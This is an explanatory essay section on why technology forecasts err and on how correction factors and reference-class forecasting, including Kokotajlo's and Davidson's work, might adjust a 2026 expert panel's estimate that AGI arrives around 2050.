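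The gap between a demonstration and general use could also explain why some forecasts are too early. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* (2026) describes how buying rules, staff training, old habits and incompatible equipment slow the adoption of a working product. Engineers tend to overlook these obstacles because they don't encounter them in the laboratory. VideaHealth, a company whose software finds cavities in dental X-rays, learned that dentists most liked its coloured overlays, which helped them persuade patients to have a filling.

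This fits driverless cars and the laboratory discoveries of 1979–83, of which one in 101 was in wide use twenty years later. But NIF had no customers to win over and still missed its ignition target by 12 years. In other cases, such as COVID-19 vaccines and AI revenue in 2025, use spread faster than forecasters expected.

### Amara's law

Some people explain errors in both directions by Amara's law, which holds that we overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Roy Amara was president of the Institute for the Future, a research group. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates his wording to 1978, but Ridley's *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* says the date is unclear and that colleagues suggest the 1960s or 1970s. The idea goes back to at least 1965, when the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider cited a similar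 "modern maxim" that people expect too much of one year and too little of five or ten. Bill Gates's 1996 version, quoted by WIST (2023), compares two years with ten.

The scored forecasts include many that were too early and many that were too late, at both short and long range. If the law also held for dates, the short-range forecasts would have been too early and the long-range ones too late.

| Horizon | Too early | Too late |
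|---|---|---|
| Up to about five years | Driverless cars, trial schedules, *AI 2027* on the year 2025 | COVID-19 vaccines, AI scores in 2022–25, AI revenue in 2025 |
| Twenty years or more | Fusion plants, Kahn and Wiener's list, machines doing any human work by 1985 | Solar prices, wind costs, the Putnam mathematics competition |

AI forecasts since 2021 are the clearest exception to the first half of Amara's law. Most of them looked one to four years ahead, and those that were wrong mostly predicted that progress would come later than it did. A defender of the law could reply that Amara was talking about a technology's effect, and that a benchmark score has no effect on anyone. That objection is fair for the benchmarks but weaker for the revenue figures, which measure what customers paid.

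Expecting linear growth when an effect grows exponentially can, by itself, produce both halves of the law. Suppose the effect starts at 1 and doubles every year, while the forecaster expects it to rise by 4 every year. After one year the forecast is 5 and the effect is 2. After four years they are almost equal, at 17 and 16, and after five the forecast is 21 and the effect is 32. The first half appears only if the forecaster overestimates the early pace. The students who saw the pollution index underestimated growth from the start, so their error matches only the second half.

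The long-run half of the law may be true in a way that lists of forecasts can't capture. Lin repeats a former defence official's remark that the military value of electricity came from radio, radar and satellites rather than from electrocuting enemy troops. The technology collections leave out unforeseen uses like these. Digitopoly similarly attributes the long-run half to changes that build on one another and that nobody can forecast in detail. If so, the law is a reason to expect surprises from a technology that succeeds, but it doesn't show whether a particular date should move earlier or later.

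### How much so few cases can settle

With seven explanations and only ten errors that have a direction, at least one explanation is likely to fit well by luck. If coin tosses decided an explanation's predictions, it would match at least seven of the ten directions 17% of the time. With seven such explanations, the chance that at least one would match that many is about 73%.

Several explanations also predict the same error in the same case. The fusion planners had high hopes, a detailed plan, a budget to win and large machines to build, so we can't tell from their early dates which of these mattered. Anyone who tests the explanations now already knows the outcomes, and may be tempted to classify cases to fit an explanation, for example when deciding whether a vaccine counts as a physical technology.

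How people chose the cases also matters. The fusion, driverless car and early AI forecasts are familiar because they failed, and all three were too early. For the doctors, trials, vaccines, wind power, the AI survey and the tournament, researchers collected the forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes. In four of those six cases the forecasts were too late, in one they were too early, and in one the errors were balanced. Experts' reputation for expecting technology too soon may therefore come partly from which failures people like to retell. Six cases are too few to establish this, especially as one concerns deaths rather than technology.

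Comparing two forecasts by the same people is more informative, because their temperament and training are the same in both. The wind experts were far more wrong about cost than about turbine size, so their error can't come only from a general tendency to expect slow progress.

The trial investigators' forecasts offer a partial test of whether wishful thinking or the planning fallacy better explains their optimism. The investigators presumably wanted their treatments to work at least as much as they wanted to finish on time, yet they overestimated the chance of a significant benefit by 17 percentage points and the chance of closing on time by 59. The two figures come from different sets of trials, but the planning fallacy, in which people leave delays out of their plans, explains such a large gap better than wishful thinking does.

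## Which past cases should AI timelines be compared with?

The usual remedy for the planning fallacy is to set the plan aside and look at how similar projects turned out. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman learned this while helping to write a school curriculum in Israel. Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, retells the story from an article by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo. Each team member wrote down how long the work would take, and the answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. When the team's curriculum expert was then asked how long comparable teams had taken, he admitted that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven to ten years. The team carried on anyway and finished eight years later.

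In Kahneman and Lovallo's terms, an inside view is a forecast based on the details of a plan, and an outside view is one based on the record of similar cases. The curriculum expert knew the record when he wrote down his first estimate, but he didn't think to use it.

### How planners use the method

Reference-class forecasting applies the outside view in three steps. A planner first chooses a set of similar past projects, called the reference class, which must be large enough for statistical analysis but narrow enough for the projects to be comparable. The planner then works out how their results were distributed, and finally places the new project in that distribution.

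In 2004, Flyvbjerg and a consulting firm used data from finished projects to calculate how much planners at the British transport ministry should add to a cost estimate. The addition depends on how much risk of a further overrun the planner will accept.

| Type of project | Projects in the class | Addition for a 50% chance of staying within budget | Addition for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roads | 172 | 15% | 32% |
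| Bridges and tunnels | 34 | 23% | 55% |
| Rail | 46 | 40% | 57% |

Consultants first applied these figures to a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated a basic cost of £255 million and added 25% for risk and optimism, which brought the total to about £320 million. Adding 40% to the basic cost instead gave £357 million, and adding 57% gave £400 million, so the consultants concluded that the promoters' estimate was too low. The example shows how the method works but doesn't test it, because nobody yet knew what the line would cost.

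Evidence that the method improves forecasts is thinner than its reputation suggests. In one of the experiments Flyvbjerg cites, new college students expected on average to do better than 84% of their peers. Another group, first asked about their own and their peers' entrance scores, gave ratings that were 20% lower but still too high. When Buehler's students used their past assignments to predict the next one, their errors averaged out to zero, but their typical miss stayed the same size. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues also reviewed several hundred transport forecasts, but none used a reference class, so they could not directly compare forecasts made with and without one.

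The main argument for using the method in transport is that the error is stable. Rail projects cost 44.7% more than forecast on average, and cost forecasts for transport projects had not become more accurate in 70 years. If planners keep making the same error, adding the usual overrun will improve their estimates on average. Flyvbjerg warns that a suitable class of past cases is harder to find for unfamiliar technologies, and that the method can miss outcomes more extreme than any in the past.

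### One case belongs to many classes

The British categories illustrate a wider difficulty in choosing a comparison class. They count a guided bus on wheels as a road project and a guided bus on tracks as a rail project, so two quite similar bus lines need additions of 15% and 40%. A planner could also defend putting either line in a class of all guided buses, which would have a third figure.

Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing comparison cases the reference class problem. Any single case belongs to many classes with different records, and nothing in the records shows which class to use. Alan Hájek has argued that the problem affects versions of all the main interpretations of probability, though some philosophers treat it as a difficulty only for people who define probability as a frequency. Someone who thinks of probability as a degree of belief still has to decide which facts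 about a case to base the belief on.

AGI could be compared with software, expensive research programmes, inventions that changed how people work, or other things that AI researchers have forecast. People also don't always distinguish between using past events and using past forecasts for comparison. The curriculum expert used past events when he recalled how long similar projects took, while the transport planners used past forecasts when they measured how far estimates had missed. A correction factor for AI timelines has to come from past forecasts, because the time that past inventions took doesn't show how far predictions about them missed.

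### One forecast with many corrections

A suitable forecast to correct comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed from 20 April to 11 May 2026. The question defined AGI as an AI system on sale that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster said 2047.

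The experts' date is 24 years after 2026. The table multiplies those 24 years by correction factors from earlier sections, and by the factor of 1.5 that Levermore used to test the 2016 survey. The resulting dates are illustrations, not forecasts.

| Source of the correction | Factor | Resulting date |
|---|---|---|
| Wind experts on onshore costs, 2015 | About 0.1 | 2028 |
| Hospice doctors, mean ratio of 5.3 | 0.19 | About 2030 |
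| Contest forecasts of the MATH benchmark, 2021 | About 0.2 | 2031 |
| Solar specialists, 2007 | 0.3–0.5 | 2033–2038 |
| Vaccine specialists, 2020 | 0.6–0.7 | 2040–2043 |
| A factor of 1.5, applied sooner | 0.67 | 2042 |
| No correction | 1 | 2050 |
| A factor of 1.5, applied later | 1.5 | 2062 |
| Google on driverless cars, 2012 | 1.6 | 2064 |
| Fusion estimate for 1993 | Above 1.7 | After 2067 |
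| Fusion plan, 1976 | At least 2.3 | 2081 or later |
| Simon and Newell on chess, 1958 | 3.9 | 2120 |

The fusion estimate for 1993 put a demonstration plant 19.3 years away. After 33 years, nobody has built one, so the wait is already 1.7 times as long as estimated (33 ÷ 19.3).

The correction based on the doctors' row depends heavily on what a reader thinks will carry over to AI timelines. Doctors predicted deaths too late, so applying their factor mechanically means dividing the 24 years by 5.3. But their error was also wishful. If experts forecast what they want, and an expert wants AGI soon, then the 24 years should be multiplied by 5.3 instead, which gives 2153. Dividing by 3.2, the ratio of median predicted to median actual survival, rather than by 5.3 gives about 2034.

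Another problem is that the panel's date of 2050 assumes AGI arrives before 2100. Multiplying every panelist's waiting time by 1.5 would push any date after about 2075 past 2100, where that condition no longer holds. Without the condition, the year by which the panel sees an even chance of AGI is later, and an unconditional estimate should start from that year. If the chance of arrival this century is 80%, that year is roughly 2057, when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, because 62.5% of 80% is 50%.

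### Later, earlier or unchanged

People who move AI dates later argue that ambitious technologies arrive later than forecast. Fusion plants, driverless cars and most of Kahn and Wiener's innovations missed their dates, and the AI founders' forecasts were decades too early. The panel's definition also leaves plenty of room for delay, since AGI would not count as having arrived if even one non-physical occupation could not yet be automated. Under Flyvbjerg's rule for transport, anyone who wants a smaller correction than usual must show that they estimate better than the forecasters in the reference class did.

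But many of those forecasts came from people describing their own projects. The closest equivalent in AI is a date from the head of a company trying to build AGI. Sarma and colleagues report that some leaders of the top AI laboratories expect AGI within one to four years. Multiplying four years by 1.7 gives about seven years, or 2033, and by 2.3 gives about nine, or 2035. Both factors are minimums, but the results are still well before 2050. So a reader could believe that AI builders are as overoptimistic as the fusion planners have so far proved to be, and still think the panel's date is too late.

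Others move AI dates earlier because most of the recent forecasts that missed had put AI progress too late. One of the panel's own forecasts may also prove too late. In the same survey, the median expert expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with more than seven months left, METR reported 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

Sarma and colleagues also find that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and they argue that this agreement strengthens the evidence. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* finds that every group of forecasters has shortened its estimates in recent years, but it describes none of them as especially reliable. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who answer surveys, trade on markets and build models all see the same new AI systems.

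Forecasts have not always moved in the same direction either. Three researchers at the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, moved their AGI dates later during 2025, according to *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026). Kokotajlo and Lifland then moved theirs earlier in 2026. Tracking the same people avoids one weakness of repeated surveys, where the average can change because different people answer.

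Even if past forecasts were too late, the panel may already have allowed for that. Its members answered more than three years after ChatGPT appeared and had seen many forecasts fail. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, the average expected impact of AI by 2040 rose on a ten-level scale, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. If they were already adjusting for their earlier caution, moving their dates earlier would correct for the same error twice.

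A third option is to leave the date at 2050. Levermore found that the 2016 survey's milestone forecasts scored best without any shift, but that result came mainly from forecasts of up to ten years. A simpler argument is that a reader who can't tell which way the error goes has no reason to prefer 2062 to 2042, but many of the dates in the 2022 survey were far too late. Leaving the date unchanged is still a judgment about the size of the error, as is choosing a factor of 1.5.

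Finally, some people prefer evidence about AI itself to correcting AI timelines by the errors in other forecasts. Their best historical example is a 1995 textbook in which Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965 and extended the line. Gruetzemacher and colleagues report that the line correctly predicted 1997 as the year a program would overtake Kasparov, and call this an exception among mostly ineffective AI forecasts. Simon and Newell had missed the same event by 29 years. The comparison favours the trend line, though, because Russell and Norvig were looking only two years ahead. Chess skill also has a widely accepted measure, whereas Gruetzemacher and colleagues could find none for progress towards human-level AI.

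### Kokotajlo's criticism of the "outside view"

In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) gives a reason to distrust many of these corrections. He argues that reference-class forecasting earned its good reputation from studies of one specific method, and that people now claim this reputation for much looser reasoning. He has heard people use “outside view” for things such as extending a trend, averaging several models, deferring to experts, and doubting a claim because it sounds like science fiction. He roughly estimates that only about 20% of uses of the term involve a reference class. He lists Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors model as both an outside view and an inside view, because he has heard people call it both.

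In one of Kokotajlo's examples, which resembles the correction factors in the table, someone notices a bias towards X and moves their estimate away from X "in accordance with the outside view". Kokotajlo objects that the person has chosen the size of the shift by intuition and hasn't looked for biases in the other direction. He accepts that such a correction may be sensible, but thinks people should not appeal to the authority of reference classes to justify it. He also credits the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky with pointing out that a true reference class needs a larger sample and closer similarity than an analogy. One test of similarity is whether the new case differs from the members of the class no more than they differ from each other. By that test, Edinburgh's tram belongs in a class of railways, but AGI would not belong in a class of fusion machines.

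Kokotajlo recommends that people stop using the term "outside view" and say exactly which method they mean. In a later review of *Taboo “Outside View”*, a critic replied that people also misuse words such as "truth" and "entropy", but nobody gives up those words because of it. The critic found the distinction very useful in practice and only asked speakers to be more specific. Another reader defended the term as a name for reasoning from patterns rather than from mechanisms. Kokotajlo called the critic's milder advice sensible but stood by his own.

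This disagreement is mostly about vocabulary. Both sides would ask anyone who doubles an AI timeline where the factor of two came from. Kokotajlo also accepts some uses of reference classes for AI, and gives a report by Tom Davidson as an example.

### Davidson's four classes

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) uses classes of events to estimate the chance of AGI without looking at how capable AI has become. Davidson imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since learned only how much effort has gone into the field and that it has not yet produced AGI.

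The simplest version uses a rule that Laplace devised for a person who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past *N* days. Under this rule, the chance that it will rise the next day is (*N* + 1) ÷ (*N* + 2). If 64 years of research have not produced AGI, the chance of another year without it is 65/66. The chance of 16 such years in a row is 65/81, or about 80%, so the chance of AGI by 2036 is about 20%.

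However, the same rule gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and 91% within ten years, which is far too high for such an ambitious project. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a much lower starting chance. If this is 1/*N*, then after *n* years without success, the chance for the next year is 1/(*N* + *n*). With a starting chance of 1/300 and 64 years without success, the chance is 1/364 for the next year and about 4% over the next 16 years.

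He uses four reference classes to choose the starting chance. The table adds what each would imply for AGI by 2036 under this formula.

| Reference class | Starting chance per year | Chance of AGI by 2036 | How informative Davidson finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3,000 to 1/50, with 1/300 as a conservative estimate | 0.5% to 12%, with 4% for 1/300 | Most |
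| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 8% | Somewhat |
| Other major technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 | Below 9%, or below 4% | Weakly |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | 6% | Least |

Mathematical conjectures are the class with the best data, but Davidson doubts that proving one is much like building AGI. He has 11 examples of the most relevant class, with a median completion time of 75 years, but he chose them from successful fields and had to adjust for that. He considers all four arguments fairly weak and says a reasonable person's numbers could differ from his by a factor of three or more.

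Counting researchers' time or computing power instead of calendar years raises the chance, because both have been growing quickly. In his central estimates, the chance by 2036 is 4% counting calendar years, 8% counting researchers' time and 15% counting computing power. Combining these approaches gives 8%, and other assumptions he finds plausible give from 1% to 18%.

One commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an explanation of the model, argues that AI research has no clear "first trial" whose chance of success anyone could estimate, and calls the result useless. Davidson had anticipated part of this objection. He does not claim that research consists of independent trials, and he argues that the choice of inputs affects the results far more than this assumption does. He also tried a model in which researchers must complete several steps in order, and after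 a few decades its yearly chance of success was within a factor of two of the original model's. His response answers the objection about trials better than the one about the starting chance of success, and that chance remains largely a matter of judgment.

Such classes account for little of today's expectations, as a comparison with the expert panel shows. Starting in 2026, the version based on calendar years gives a 6% chance of AGI by 2050 with a starting chance of 1/300, and 17% with 1/50. The panel's median answers imply about 40%, half of its 80% for 2100. Davidson's combined estimate for 2100 is 20%, and even his high estimate is 35%. The definitions differ somewhat, but most of the gap presumably comes from evidence that Davidson deliberately left out, such as what AI can already do. He meant his estimate as a starting point, to be updated with that evidence.

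### What a correction needs in order to transfer

A correction estimated from one set of forecasts will improve another only if the two sets are alike in the ways that affect the error. The forecasters should have similar knowledge, incentives and feedback, and the events should be of a similar kind and about as far in the future. The error also has to be stable over time, because correcting for a mistake that forecasters no longer make introduces a new one.

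The panel consists of scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and experienced forecasters. They are predicting an unprecedented event about 24 years away and will get no direct feedback until it happens. The table compares their situation with the earlier cases.

| Past forecasts | Similar to the panel's forecast | Different | Was the error stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospice doctors | Experts answering researchers in private | Certain event, days to months away, with quick feedback | Usually too late in hospices, but not in cancer clinics |
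| Trial investigators | Experts in active research | Predicted their own projects over a short period | Unknown, from one survey |
| Vaccine specialists | Experts, mostly judging other people's work | About 15 months ahead, with vaccines already in final tests | Unknown, from one event |
| Fusion planners | New technology, decades ahead, slow feedback | Early dates could help to win funding | Always too early, but for one technology |
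| Kahn and Wiener | Decades ahead, slow feedback | Two authors judging 100 innovations | Varied widely between fields |
| Solar and wind experts | Specialists surveyed about the distant future | Price of a product already on sale | No, wind costs and turbine sizes needed different factors |
| AI pioneers | Same field, similar goal, 10 to 30 years ahead | Almost no earlier progress to judge from | Not repeated in later forecasts of narrower tasks |
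| AI researchers, 2016 and 2022 | Similar experts, questions and incentives | Narrower tasks, mostly within ten years | No, balanced in 2016 and too late in 2022 |
| AI benchmark forecasters since 2021 | Same technology, some similar experts | Test scores one to four years ahead, with quick feedback | No, some groups corrected it within a year |
| Carmakers and Google | AI that has to work outside the laboratory | Companies predicting their own products | Four famous failures can't show this |

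No past case matches the panel's forecasts in every respect. The forecasts most similar in subject and forecasters were mostly for less than ten years ahead. Most of the forecasts made for decades ahead were about power plants, prices or mixed lists of inventions.

The AI pioneers come closest to being an exception, because they predicted something like AGI over a similar period. Later forecasts of narrower tasks did not show the same error, and correcting for it would have made the 2016 milestone forecasts much less accurate. But forecasts of the broad goal may still be too early. In 1965 Simon expected that by 1985 machines would be able to do any work a man can do. They still can't, so his forecast was at least 41 years too early, and no later forecast of the same goal has come true yet. This is probably the best remaining argument for a later date, although it rests on a handful of forecasts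 from people who had never seen a capable AI system.

Even if no class matches perfectly, several weak ones together may still be informative, as Davidson hopes his are. For the correction factors, however, even the direction of the combined result depends on how one averages them. Nine rows in the earlier table have a factor measured from past forecasts (using midpoints for ranges and minimums for fusion). Their ordinary average is about 1.2, which moves the panel's date later, to 2055. Their geometric average, in which halving and doubling cancel out, is about 0.7, which moves the date earlier, to 2042, or to 2046 if the wind experts are left out. These nine cases are also only the ones that researchers happened to study or people happened to remember.

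### Widening the range

Even if past forecasts erred in different directions, they may still show that the panel's range is too narrow. In Flyvbjerg's description of reference-class forecasting, the forecaster moves the best guess towards the average of the class and widens the range around it towards the range of the class. Moving the best guess requires a class with a known average error, but widening the range requires only evidence that similar forecasts have often missed by more than the forecasters expected. Outcomes for energy technologies, for example, often fell outside the forecast ranges.

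For example, a reader could keep the panel's median of 2050 and use a factor of 1.5 to move the dates on either side further from it. Dividing the 13 years until the panel's 25% date by 1.5 moves that date from 2039 to about 2035. Multiplying the 39 years until the 75% date by 1.5 moves that date from 2065 to about 2084. The factor is again an illustration, but the reader can use it this way without knowing which way the panel errs.

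Widening a forecast range can also be a mistake. The benchmark ranges in the AI Digest survey for 2025 were already well calibrated, so widening them would have made them worse. That survey looked only one year ahead, and Sarma and colleagues point out that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts to check calibration against. A range wide enough to include almost every date is also of very little use to a planner.

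Still, a wider range can change a decision even when the median stays the same. British transport planners choose between the 50% and 80% figures according to how badly an overrun would hurt them, and users of AI timelines can do something similar. A government that needs ten years to prepare for AGI should care more that the early end of the range moved from 2039 to 2035 than about the median, while an investor who would go bankrupt waiting for AGI should look at the late dates.

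Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts to prepare for a range of futures instead of planning around one date. They suggest that governments decide in advance what evidence would make them revise their plans. For example, they think planners should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or if AI automates more than half of AI research.
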